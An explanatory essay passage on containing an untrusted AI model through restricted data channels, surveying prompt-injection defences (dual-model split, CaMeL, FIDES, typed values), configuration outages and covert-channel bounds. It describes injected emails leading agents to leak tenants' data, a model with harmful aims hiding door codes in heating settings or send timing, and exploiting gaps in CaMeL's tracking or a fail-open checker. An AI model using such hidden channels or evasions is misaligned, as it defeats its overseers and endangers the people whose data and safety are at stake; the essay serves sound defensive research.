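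Lists of permitted types are more convenient, since the program gets its objects back directly. PHP's loading function accepts such a list as an option, and replaces any object whose type isn't on it with a placeholder that lacks the original type's methods. Paragon Initiative Enterprises labels such lists "PROBABLY SAFE", but adds that many attacks on PHP exploited bugs in the loading function itself. The PHP Manual tells programmers not to load untrusted input with this function "regardless of" the list, because creating objects can cause PHP to load and run code.

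The list can also contain mistakes. If a programmer leaves the option out, PHP permits every type. In 2016 a developer explained in PHP's bug tracker that someone had tried to use the option in a test program but made a mistake that would have allowed every type. PHP 7.1 began to reject settings of the wrong kind, which earlier versions had silently ignored.

Choosing which types to allow is hard even for people who know the software well. The LangChain flaw of May 2026, which had a severity of 8.2, arose because some older functions permitted every type that LangChain considered trustworthy, far more than they needed. Some of these functions had also exposed applications in December. A type that belongs on the list today may gain a dangerous method in a later version, and whoever adds that method may not know that the list exists.

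The PHP manual recommends adding a cryptographic code to data that a program stores and later reloads, to reveal whether anyone has changed it. This would stop an outsider from editing a session file, but it offers little protection in a containment channel, where the untrusted model is the legitimate author of the data. The code would confirm only that the model's record had arrived unchanged. LangChain's saved data would also have passed this check, because the application itself had written the dangerous record.

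Plain values are therefore the better choice for a containment channel, and the heating system loses nothing by using them, because its three settings are one word and two numbers. The note is harder to make safe. The boiler's software can ignore it, but the system's builders would have to make sure that every other program that stores, logs or displays the note treats it as plain text.

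## What changes when the reader is another language model?

An ordinary program can store or print the note in a heating record as plain text, but any text a language model reads may influence what it does next. Suppose the building's owners add a second model, which reads the week's heating records, answers tenants' emails and orders repairs. If a note contains a request to send the tenants' contact details to an outside address, the second model may send them. The fourth premise then fails, even though the record is valid and every parser has worked correctly. The request could also come from a tenant's email, if the heating model copied it into the note.

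Prompt injection is named after SQL injection (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, 2025), but it is harder to fix. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the query and the visitor's text to the database separately. A language model has no separate input for data. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as F(p || d), where F is the model, p is the developer's prompt, d is the data, and || joins the two texts into one. Developers can label the data, and AI companies train models to ignore instructions there, but the model still bases its next step on the whole text. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) identifies this as the root cause of prompt injection and contrasts it with the memory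 markings that stop a processor from running data.

### A JSON record with a summary in it

Newer models resist most of these attacks. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) replayed 22,899 injected emails from an earlier contest against GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, in an agent without added defences. The model resisted 97.2% of them, and the other 649 succeeded. Cheng and Tsao then tested whether a JSON record would stop those 649. The record had fields for the sender, the subject, a summary and a list of actions, so most of it was free text.

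| Set-up | Successful attacks out of 649 |
|---|---|
| One agent writes the record and can also send email | 92 (14.2%) |
| One agent reads the emails, another acts on its ordinary text | 2 (0.3%) |
| One agent reads the emails, another acts on its JSON record | 0 |

These figures probably make all three set-ups look more effective than they are. The pool contained only attacks that had already worked once, and a model's answers vary, so some might have failed on a second try even without any defence. The attacks also weren't written to survive conversion into a record.

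Injected material reached the JSON summary in 63.7% of cases, but the acting model didn't follow it. Splitting the agent in two ensures that the model reading the emails can't send any, but the acting model could still follow an instruction in a summary field.

### One model reads, another acts

The programmer Simon Willison proposed this split in April 2023. In the design that Willison (2023) described in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools, and a privileged model has tools but never reads untrusted text. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, passes material between them. If the building manager asks for a repair order that includes a tenant's complaint, the design works like this:

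1. The privileged model reads the manager's request and plans the steps.
2. It asks the orchestrator to have the quarantined model find the complaint in the tenant's email.
3. The orchestrator stores the answer in a variable and tells the privileged model only the variable's name.
4. The privileged model calls the printing tool and gives it that name.
5. The orchestrator replaces the name with the stored text when the tool runs.

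An injection in the email can put the wrong text on the repair order, but it can't make the privileged model choose a different tool. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) models this design formally and assumes that the attacker fully controls the quarantined model's answers. An answer may then depend on anything in the query, including secrets. If the quarantined model received the tenants' phone numbers along with the email, those numbers could end up on the repair order, so the model should receive only the data it needs.

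The design has trouble with decisions that depend on untrusted text. If the manager asks the system to call a plumber only when an email reports a leak, the system has to act on what the email says. One solution is to show the privileged model a summary of the email. *ORBIT* (2026) tests a defence in which the quarantined model writes this summary and is told to leave out anything that resembles a directive. This relies on the quarantined model following the developer's instructions rather than the attacker's, even though it has already read the attacker's text.

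### Numbers and fixed choices only

Jacob and colleagues replace the summary with typed values, in a method they call type-directed privilege separation. The quarantined model can send the privileged model four types of value, each for a different reason:

- *Integers*, such as a score or a line number, consist only of digits, and an instruction needs words.
- *Decimals* cover prices and measurements, and are safe for the same reason.
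- *Booleans* can only be true or false.
- *Fixed choices* are text, but the developer writes and vets every option in advance. An attacker may influence which option the model picks but can't add a new one.

A record or a list can combine several values. Constrained decoding ensures that the quarantined model's output follows the format. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep working across many requests, also requires the quarantined model's answers to follow a schema.

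Jacob and colleagues set a low limit on list length because a long list could carry encoded text. With one number per character, 200 integers can encode a 200-character note.

Single numbers need a limit too, and the integer type doesn't include one. A 396-digit integer can encode any 200-character note. A range such as 0 to 10 prevents this, but developers may need a separate check to enforce it. An ordinary model is unlikely to decode a strange number and follow the result. The risk is greater in a containment system if both models are copies of one model with harmful aims, since they might use the same encoding without having agreed on it.

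The idea has precedents. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), Willison's design already let the privileged model see restricted answers, such as which of several classes a text belongs to. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an invoice-collecting agent in which a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still get a malicious file included, but could have done the same by sending a real invoice.

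### Shopping, scheduling and fixing bugs

Jacob and colleagues tested their method on three tasks in which the agent has to make decisions based on untrusted text.

The shopping agent received 500 requests in WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products. It tried each request five times, and a request counted as a success if at least three attempts earned full marks. The untrusted text was in the product reviews. In the defended version, the quarantined model scored each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supported the product and again on how relevant it was. The privileged model used the median scores and the number of reviews. The attack was text at the end of one review that claimed the product was a banned substance and told the agent to leave the page.

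Using the median also limits how far one dishonest reviewer can move the overall score. If five reviews score 8, 8, 9, 9 and 9, changing a 9 to 0 lowers the median from 9 to 8, but the average from 8.6 to 6.8.

The calendar agent arranged 100 meetings by email between pairs of simulated people. The quarantined model turned the other person's emails into a list of one-hour slots from a single week. It also stored a description of the meeting in a variable that the privileged model couldn't read. In the attack, the other person asked for the user's whole calendar, and it succeeded if the agent's emails contained private information from the calendar.

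The third agent worked on 180 real bug reports from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. The quarantined model read each report, chose from about 50 categories of bug, estimated how extensive the repair would be, and listed suspicious parts of the code. It identified each part by a file number and two line numbers. Another model, which never saw the report, used this information to write three repair plans. A judge that had seen the report picked the best plan but returned only its number. The privileged model then made the repair, using the winning plan and the list of suspicious code. The attack was an instruction, placed at the end of the bug report, to create an unrelated file.

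| Task and model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Task success, undefended | Task success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Calendar, GPT-4o | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

The small gains in shopping and scheduling amount to three requests and one meeting, which could easily be chance. The loss in bug fixing is much larger, with 123 bugs fixed by the undefended agent and 81 by the defended one. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the bug reports, where explanations in ordinary language are often important for the repair. A file number and a category can show where the problem is, but not what the user expected the program to do.

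### What do the zeros show?

The zeros were expected because the attack text couldn't reach the privileged model, so the experiments mainly confirm that the software implements the design correctly. These zeros are stronger evidence than a zero from a detector, which might miss the next attack, but they cover only attacks that work by getting an instruction to the privileged model.

Jacob and colleagues exclude attacks that mislead the agent with false but well-typed values. In the shopping test, an attack succeeded if the agent visited the right product and then chose another. An attacker could also try to cause this by getting the quarantined model to give good reviews low scores. The experiment didn't test this, because each task had only one fixed attack text, written to instruct an agent that reads it directly. Fixed texts are a weak test of any defence because real attackers can adapt.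 Dongol cites a study in which attacks adapted to their target got past twelve recent defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. Typed values would block an adapted instruction too, but an attacker who knows the schema would probably try to change the values instead.

The guarantee also depends on correctly identifying which text is untrusted. The shopping agent's privileged model still reads the rest of the product page, which the seller usually writes on a real site. The calendar agent treats the user's calendar as trusted, but it also saves the other person's description of the meeting there. If it reads that entry while arranging a later meeting, it must treat the description as untrusted. LangChain's developers faced a similar problem when their software reloaded data it had saved.

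People also had to design each format by hand. Jacob and colleagues set aside 52 bug reports for development and did considerable testing before settling on a schema. They leave automatic schema design to future work. If a model designed the schema, people would still have to vet the fixed choices in it.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Two other systems build on Willison's design but differ in what they let through. In CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, the privileged model writes a Python program from the user's request before anyone has opened the untrusted data. The program can use that data, but the model never sees it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that untrusted data may determine which of the program's existing branches runs but can't add a new one. In the plumber example, the program could ask the quarantined model whether the email reports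 a leak and call the plumber if the answer is yes. CaMeL also tracks where each value came from and checks it against security rules before a tool uses it. One rule might forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets its planning model see more. FIDES labels every piece of data to show whether it is trusted and who may read it. If a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES hides the text in a variable. The planner may open the variable, but everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, and the rules block consequential actions such as bank transfers. Alternatively, the planner can query a quarantined model whose output must fit a fixed format. FIDES ranks formats by how much information they can carry, with Booleans lowest, fixed choices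 next and free text highest. A rule can then permit an action based on an untrusted Boolean, because the attacker's influence is limited to one bit.

| Design | What the acting model can read of the untrusted text |
|---|---|
| Willison's original | variable names, or a choice from fixed classes |
| CaMeL | nothing, but its program can branch on the text |
| FIDES | Booleans and fixed choices if the rules allow them, or everything, with restrictions on later actions |
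| Jacob and colleagues | numbers, Booleans, fixed choices and short lists of these |

Costa and colleagues did not test restricted answers, because they judged them unnecessary for most tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark they used. The three experiments by Jacob and colleagues are therefore better evidence about typed values than the FIDES results. The FIDES results do show that the rules matter, since no attacks succeeded with the rules on and 21 succeeded with them off. Those 21 succeeded because the planner sometimes opened a variable and then followed the instructions in it. Against an ordinary agent, 152 attacks succeeded.

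*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL completes half as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks when its rules are switched on. The paper also identifies gaps in how CaMeL tracks secrets. CaMeL updates a variable's label only on the branch that the program takes, so a variable that the program leaves unchanged can reveal which branch it took. CaMeL also retries after a failure, and whether the rules blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, so many attempts can reveal the whole secret. These gaps matter especially for containment, because a privileged model with harmful aims could write a program that exploits them.

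People can approve actions that the rules block, but frequent requests for approval are tiring. Kolluri and colleagues extended FIDES so that its planner knows the rules in advance and can ask a person to approve a text once instead of every action based on it. This reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. But if the person misses an injection in the text, the system treats that text as trusted from then on.

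### Passing text from agent to agent

No independent group seems to have repeated the three experiments by Jacob and colleagues, but work from 2026 has tested related designs in new settings. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A database agent retrieved information about job applicants, a coordinator had it summarized, and a notification agent was supposed to send the summary to a colleague. The database contained an injected instruction, which the first two agents correctly treated as data. The coordinator then included the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' information to an outside address.

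Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for untrusted values. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with separate channels. The attack is therefore possible, but it was already rare with CaMeL on each agent. Separate channels made agents less successful at their tasks, though the drop was smaller for stronger models.

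Some of the researchers who worked on typed values have since moved towards short texts. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed formats are rigid and laborious to design, and often make agents much less useful. In their system, the model that reads untrusted text sends the acting model brief hints about its next step. The software limits the length of each hint and runs an injection detector on the text. The researchers report that this prevented attacks while keeping task success high.

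The security of this approach depends on the assumption that short injections rarely work on the strongest models. In the earlier bug-fixing experiment, however, an attack text of under 170 characters succeeded against GPT-5.2 in 178 of 180 cases. The comparison isn't exact, because the undefended agent read that text as part of its assignment, and creating a harmless file may not seem very suspicious. The result still suggests that a 200-character limit does not make the heating note safe.

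The heating system's builders could give the second model only the three fixed settings and keep the note for people. If the model needs the reason for a setting, they could replace the note with a choice from eight reasons, such as a complaint about cold, a public holiday or a repair. This would raise the number of possible records from 2,600 to 20,800, or a little over 14 bits. The model would no longer receive a report that a radiator is making a strange noise unless the list included it.

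## What harm can a valid record still do?

A heating record that sets the mode to frost protection, the temperature to 5 degrees and the hours to 24 is valid. These settings are sensible for an office that is empty over a holiday, but could be fatal in an occupied care home in January. The boiler would receive exactly the record that the checker approved and carry it out correctly.

The fourth premise doesn't rule this out, because the boiler's designers wanted the temperature field to control the boiler. Any parameter controls the machine that uses it, so only the fifth premise excludes settings that are valid but harmful. Other systems have the same problem. An A2UI agent, for example, could build a misleading login screen entirely from approved components.

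### Checking a value against the world

A range check compares one value with fixed limits. It rejects a temperature of 200 degrees, but the limits must be wide enough for every legitimate use. The heating record allows 5 degrees because an empty building needs little more than that to keep its pipes from freezing. A range check would probably also have passed the 180-minute meeting in Ray's calendar test, since some meetings last three hours.

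A check across fields compares the values in a record with each other. The building's engineers might adopt these rules:

| Mode | Permitted temperatures | Permitted hours | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Frost protection | 5 to 8 | 24 | 4 |
| Economy | 15 to 19 | 1 to 24 | 120 |
| Comfort | 19 to 23 | 1 to 24 | 120 |

This reduces the 2,600 possible settings to 245 and removes contradictions such as comfort mode at 6 degrees. A schema can include such rules because JSON Schema has keywords that apply a rule only under a certain condition. JSON Schema is less suited to comparing two numbers, such as requiring a lower temperature at night than by day. Dusseault, Wright and Andrews explain in *JSON Schema*, a working draft from May 2026, that validation is quick and simple because it doesn't have to look up data elsewhere in the record. With only 26 temperatures, the engineers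 could still list every permitted pair.

The care-home record passes both kinds of check because its three values are consistent with each other. To reject it, a program would need to know that people are in the building and that it is freezing outside, and neither fact is in the record. A schema can't take such facts into account. Dusseault and colleagues forbid validation rules that accept or reject a message because of "third factors", meaning anything besides the schema and the message itself. They allow for a separate check against outside data but leave it out of the standard.

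Changing that sentence in the draft would not solve the problem. *JSON Schema* (2026), the August version from the internet standards body IETF, still defines a schema as the description of a set of values. A record is either in that set or not, so if "off" is valid in July, it is also valid in January unless someone changes the schema.

Engineers can work around this limit with an ordinary program outside the schema. The program could add the outdoor temperature and the building's occupancy to each record before the check, so that a rule across fields can use them. It would need to get these facts from sensors, because the model could otherwise report that the building was empty. Or the program could write a new schema every morning. On a freezing day in the care home, it might permit only comfort mode, at 20 to 23 degrees for at least 16 hours, which leaves 36 of the 245 records.

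A check against real-world conditions covers only the conditions that someone chose to measure. If there are 60 possible outdoor temperatures and the building is either occupied or empty, there are 120 situations. Combining these with the 2,600 possible settings gives 312,000 cases. A computer can quickly apply a rule to all of them, but people have to decide on the rule, and the 120 situations don't account for a broken window or a resident with a fever.

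The program also has to repeat the check for as long as a setting applies, because a temperature that is safe in the afternoon may be dangerous after a cold night. Some harms depend on earlier records. Switching between "off" and "comfort" every few minutes could wear out the boiler, even if each setting is safe on its own.

### Three outages that began with data

Companies that run large computer systems constantly send out configuration data, the settings that control how their programs behave. Between July 2024 and November 2025, faulty configuration data triggered major outages at the security company CrowdStrike, at Google Cloud and at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites. No attacker caused these outages, and no AI wrote the data.

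CrowdStrike's program Falcon runs inside the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, and watches for attacks. A fault in the kernel can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon files that describe suspicious behaviour. The company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes such a file as a set of fields and values that "is not code or a kernel driver".

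According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition of one type of file had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for months because the 21st field always contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so Falcon never needed a 21st value. All 12 automated test cases also used a wildcard there. On July 19, 2024, a new file put a real condition in that field. The validator used the 21-field definition, so it approved the file. Falcon then read past the end of its list of values, and Windows crashed.

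CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. Many belonged to organizations that provide critical services, and TechTarget reports that the outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organizations and government agencies. The update did this damage without any foreign code running on the computers, and CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* concludes that an attacker could not have used the flaw to run code.

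Google Cloud's outage on June 12, 2025 began with a policy that contained blank fields by mistake. Google's Service Control program checks whether each request to its services is authorized and within its quota. Two weeks earlier, Google had added code for further quota checks. According to Google's full incident report, reposted by its customer Ventrata in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), this code went out region by region but never ran, because no policy used it yet. The policy with the blank fields was the first to use it. Google's databases copied that policy around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region.

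Google (2025) reports that the outage lasted three hours and affected more than 70 Cloud products, along with ten Workspace products such as Gmail. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the faulty check within 40. In one large region, however, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded a database, and recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

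A file that grew too long caused an outage at Cloudflare. The company uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a web request comes from a person or a bot, and the file lists the traits the model considers. Cloudflare (2025) traces the fault to a change in database permissions on November 18, 2025, which made a query return duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 traits, and the software had room for 200. When the duplicates took the file past 200, the software stopped with an error instead of rejecting the file, and visitors to its customers' websites saw error pages.

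Cloudflare's database produced a new file every five minutes, sometimes good and sometimes bad, so the network kept recovering and failing. Engineers first suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

An older version of Cloudflare's software kept running but wrongly gave every request a bot score of zero. Some customers had set up rules to block bots, and those rules worked as written but also blocked many genuine visitors because the scores were wrong. Of the failures, this one most resembles the care-home record.

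### Less caution with data than with code

All three companies released code in stages, but their data reached the whole system almost at once:

| Company | Release of code | Release of the faulty data |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | automated and manual tests, then its own computers, early adopters and all customers, who could stay up to two versions behind | a check by the validator, then all customers |
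| Google Cloud | region by region | worldwide within seconds |
| Cloudflare | employees first, then growing shares of customers, with automatic reversal if something went wrong | worldwide within seconds |

Speed was part of the purpose, because security companies want to respond as quickly as attackers change their methods. CrowdStrike also had reasons to think the new file was safe. The file type had passed a stress test in March, four earlier files had caused no trouble, and the validator had approved this one, but none of this tested the combination that failed.

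Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) calls the difference between the two kinds of release "a serious gap". That gap had already caused a second outage. On December 5, while trying to protect its customers from a vulnerability in React, Cloudflare made another instant configuration change that cut off 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes.

The outages are imperfect evidence about the fifth premise, because in each case the program that read the data also had a bug. A stricter schema could have prevented Google's outage by rejecting empty policy fields, and Cloudflare's by limiting its list to 200 entries without duplicates. CrowdStrike already had a checker, but the checker and the program that read the file defined the format differently, so the second premise failed. These cases therefore partly support data-only channels, provided that someone keeps the schema consistent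 with the program that reads the data.

A settings file can do as much damage as a program if the software that reads it controls millions of computers, so data should not be assumed to be safer than code. Cloudflare has decided to check the configuration files it generates as strictly as input from users. A model's records should be checked just as strictly, no matter how many earlier ones were harmless.

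CrowdStrike now releases this kind of data in stages, and Google promised to do the same with data it copies worldwide. Cloudflare reported in May 2026 that it had finished a similar change. Its software now also goes back to the last working configuration if it can't read a new one.

These remedies work better against accidents than against a model with harmful aims. A staged release catches faults that appear early and in most places. If a heating company tried each new setting in one office for a day, a setting of 5 degrees might draw some complaints in a mild week but still pass the trial, and it could then reach the care home just before a frost. Going back to the last working setting has a similar weakness, because a boiler that rejects every new record in October might keep the "off" it received in July.

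Google and Cloudflare also want some of their checks to "fail open", which means that requests still get through if the check breaks down. That makes sense for a company whose main worry is an interrupted service, but in a containment channel it would let a model get past the checker by crashing it. If the heating checker breaks down, it should block every record until it works again, while a simple thermostat keeps the building at a safe temperature.

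### Counting what a record could hide

A setting can be right for the building and still carry a hidden message. Suppose the heating model can read the tenants' phone numbers and door codes, and an outsider can see its records on an energy dashboard. The model might leak the numbers and codes through settings that keep everyone comfortable. A person reviewing a record that specifies comfort mode, 21 degrees and 14 hours can't tell whether the model chose 21 over 20 for warmth or to encode part of a message.

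Computer scientists have studied this problem for more than fifty years. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) named it and defined confinement as preventing a running program from sending information to any program except its caller, the one that asked it to do the work. In the heating system, the boiler's software corresponds to the caller. The model must be able to send it a record, and that record may then end up in a log, a dashboard or a monthly report.

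Since reviewers can't reliably recognize a hidden message, designers can instead limit how long it could be. If a format allows N different messages, then one message can carry at most log₂ N bits. For the 2,600 settings of the heating record, the limit is

log₂ 2,600 ≈ 11.3 bits.

The note can contain up to 200 keyboard characters, so it has 1 + 95 + 95² + … + 95²⁰⁰ possible versions. It can carry about 1,314 bits, or 99% of what a full record can carry. A thousand records can carry about 166 kilobytes with notes. Without notes, they can carry 1.4 kilobytes, which is still enough for about 230 words of plain English.

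Even the larger figure applies only if the schema restricts which characters the note may contain. Dusseault and colleagues define text as a string of Unicode code points, which cover the world's writing systems and number about 1.1 million. If the schema limits only the note's length, each record could carry about 4,000 bits.

These figures are upper bounds, and a real hidden message would probably be much shorter. To use all 11.3 bits, the model would have to choose freely among all 2,600 settings, including many that would make people complain. The receiver must also see the records and decode them, which usually requires some agreement with the sender unless both are copies of one model. The model also needs something worth sending, so the builders should withhold any information it doesn't need to control the heating.

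An upper bound is useful because it holds however clever the model is. No method of hiding information can fit more than log₂ N bits into one choice among N messages. The bound fails only if the model has a choice the designers didn't count, such as another outlet or when it sends a record.

The number of bits is a poor measure of harm, however. One bit is enough to reveal whether a tenant is at home tonight. A four-digit door code has 10,000 possible values, so it fits into two records without notes, and a ten-digit phone number fits into three.

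### Lowering the limit

Each restriction on the record lowers the bound. The table's last column gives the minimum number of records needed to carry a 128-bit encryption key, a common size.

| Permitted record | Possible records | Bits per record | 1,000 records | Records for a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three settings and a free note | more than 10^398 | 1,325 | 166 kB | 1 |
| Three settings and one of eight reasons | 20,800 | 14.3 | 1.8 kB | 9 |
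| Three settings | 2,600 | 11.3 | 1.4 kB | 12 |
| Three settings, with the rules across fields | 245 | 7.9 | 1.0 kB | 17 |
| The same, on a freezing day in the care home | 36 | 5.2 | 0.6 kB | 25 |

Replacing the free-text note with a choice of eight fixed reasons reduces the room for hidden messages by far the most, because the choice adds only 3 bits to the settings, compared with 1,314 for free text. The checks that protect people from harmful settings also reduce this room, because the model can't use a rejected setting to carry a message.

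The bound on leaked information can't reach zero while the model has a choice to make. If 36 settings are useful on a cold day, the model needs 5.2 bits to choose among them, and it could use that choice to send other information. If the checks left only one setting, nothing could leak, but an ordinary program could run the heating without a model.

The number of possible settings understates how much information a record can carry if the reader receives the model's original text. Dusseault and colleagues' rules require a validator to ignore differences in formatting, such as indentation or the zero in 20.0, so a single setting can be written as many different texts. The schema doesn't limit the number of spaces, so the original text could carry any amount of information. The checker can prevent this by rewriting each record in one standard form, as it would to remove repeated names. Only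 2,600 texts are then possible, one for each setting.

A standard form can also merge settings that have the same effect. Before the cross-field rules apply, 650 of the 2,600 records have the mode "off" with various temperatures and hours. Another 78 have a different mode but zero hours of heating. If the boiler does the same thing in all 728 cases, the checker can replace them all with a single record. This leaves 1,873 possibilities and lowers the bound by only half a bit. The merge is still worth doing because nobody watching the boiler could notice which of those 728 records was chosen.

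Limiting how often the model may send a record slows any leak. At one record a minute, a thousand records take less than 17 hours. At one a day, they take about two years and nine months. If the model can choose the minute at which it sends its daily record, it has 1,440 options, which can carry another 10.5 bits and almost double the capacity of the three settings. The checker can prevent this by holding each record and passing it on at the same time every day. But the model then couldn't react to a change in the weather, such as a sudden frost, until the next day.

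A rate limit doesn't cap the total information sent, because a receiver can keep every record. Ten years of daily settings could carry about 5.2 kilobytes. Designers who follow Armstrong and O'Rourke would compare that total with the length of the shortest message that could do harm. They can only estimate that length, and the estimate is especially uncertain if the receiver can expand a short message into something much larger, as a machine does when it builds a design from a specification.

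## Is a specification or schema safer than a program?

Suppose the heating model sends a specification instead of a record, and the specification requires 19 to 22 degrees in every office during working hours, using as little gas as possible. Because it doesn't mention nights, the planning program may produce a plan that saves gas by leaving the heating off until morning, and the pipes burst in a hard frost. The last part of the fifth premise, that nothing built from a permitted message does harm, is then false.

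### Can a computer run a specification?

In the 1980s, computer scientists argued about how much a specification differs from a program. In a 1989 article, *Specifications are not (necessarily) executable*, Ian Hayes and Cliff Jones argued that specifications should describe the properties a system must have, in whatever mathematical notation expresses them best. They said that executable languages are less expressive and tempt programmers to copy the specification's method when a better one exists.

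Fuchs (1992), in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*, replied that the worst problem in software is programs that don't do what their users wanted. Users notice such mistakes earlier if they can run the specification. Fuchs rewrote Hayes and Jones's own examples in a logic language, where the programmer states what is true and the computer searches for values that make it true.

One example was the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two others. Hayes and Jones pointed out that this definition doesn't lead directly to a method of finding it. Fuchs added that no divisor of a number is larger than the number itself. A computer can therefore try every number from 1 to 12 to find the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18, which is 6. Similarly, the whole-number square root of 20 is the number R for which R² ≤ 20 < (R + 1)². A computer that counts up from zero stops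 at 4, because 16 ≤ 20 < 25.

Other examples were harder to run. There are infinitely many Hamming numbers, which have no prime factors except 2, 3 and 5, so Fuchs's program could list them only up to a chosen limit. Hayes and Jones also wanted a notation that could express problems no program can solve, such as deciding whether an arbitrary program ever ends. They defined the square root of a decimal number as a value within 0.01 of the exact root, without indicating how to find either. Fuchs did not translate this definition, objecting that a specification should show how to construct what it describes. His objection excludes the example without showing that it could be executed.

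Hayes and Jones were therefore right that a specification language can express more than any computer can carry out. But Fuchs showed that software that can search for solutions can already run many specifications that look like pure descriptions, though slowly. *Agile specifications* (2009), a paper on mixing ordinary code with specifications, suggested that twenty years of technical advances might have made it feasible to run declarative specifications. A rule that permits specifications but forbids executable formats is therefore unstable, because better software can make the same text executable.

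### From a description of a sorted list to a program

Sorting shows how a specification becomes a program. A list Y is a sorted version of X if Y contains the same items as X, each the same number of times, and no item in Y is smaller than the one before it.

A logic language can run this description directly. It puts the items in some order, tests whether they are sorted, and tries another order if they are not. Three items have 6 possible orders, and ten have about 3.6 million. Twenty have 2.4 × 10^18, which would take 77 years to test at a billion per second.

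A synthesis tool, which derives programs from specifications, can do better. Fuchs describes rules that rewrite a specification step by step without changing its meaning. For sorting, the rules combine arranging the items with testing their order, so the program abandons an arrangement as soon as two neighbours are in the wrong order.

A coding model writes a sorting program much as a human programmer would, because its training data contained many sorting programs. This method doesn't guarantee that the program meets the specification, so something else has to check it.

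A specification can also leave choices to the builder. If two records have the same number, either can come first in a list sorted by number. A list with 100 such pairs has 2^100 correct orders, so a builder could hide a 100-bit message in a correctly sorted list even if the first model's output is limited.

The limit still helps if the specification has a fixed form. Suppose the heating model can choose only the lowest and highest temperatures and the hours when working time starts and ends. With whole degrees from 5 to 30 and whole hours from 0 to 24, there are 351 × 300 = 105,300 possible specifications, or 16.7 bits. If the planner takes one second for each, engineers can produce and inspect all its plans for a given weather forecast in about 29 hours. The model can only select one of these plans, so if any of them is dangerous, the planner needs fixing, whatever the model's aims are.

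With a free-form specification language, engineers can't make such a list. The model can then describe almost anything, and a capable builder will fill in what the description leaves out.

### How well do models build from specifications?

The best evidence comes from formal verification, which means proving that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave nine models thousands of formal specifications, most of them for a single function. Each task worked like this:

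1. The model received the specification, with blanks for the program and the proof.
2. It filled in the blanks.
3. A script looked for known ways of cheating, such as telling the verifier to assume the very thing that needs proving.
4. The verifier checked the result. If it found an error, the model received the error message and tried again, usually up to five times in all.

The tasks used the languages Dafny, Verus and Lean. The verifiers for Dafny and Verus find much of the proof automatically, while Lean needs more of it written out.

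| Language | Best single model | At least one of the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 27% |

Adding a plain-language description made no significant difference, so the formal text alone was enough to build from. The length of a specification was also a poor guide to how hard it was to meet, which is a problem for designers who hope to contain a model by keeping its specifications short.

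Most of these programs had fewer than 100 lines. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) tested larger projects, averaging 17 functions and 63 specifications each. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, met every specification in 27 of 43 projects within 90 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 came next, with 8 projects. GPT-5.5 met 87.3% of the individual specifications, but the rest tended to depend on properties of the whole project. Both companies have since released stronger models.

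Proving properties of existing programs has advanced further. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports a system that verified 92.7% of the 782 programs in an older benchmark. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, November 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents wrote over three million lines of proof to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal.

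In the benchmarks that ask for new code, people write the specification and a model writes the program. If a data-only channel permits specifications, the untrusted model can write the specification instead. A high benchmark score then indicates a weakness in the restriction, because if an ordinary coding model can build most small programs from their specifications, the untrusted model can in effect send those programs. A user who wants a harmful program needs only a second model that is willing to write it.

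### People write the specification, the model writes the proof

Many advocates of specifications in AI safety therefore prefer to let the model write code while people specify what the code must do. This abandons the data-only rule but keeps the idea of trusting only something small.

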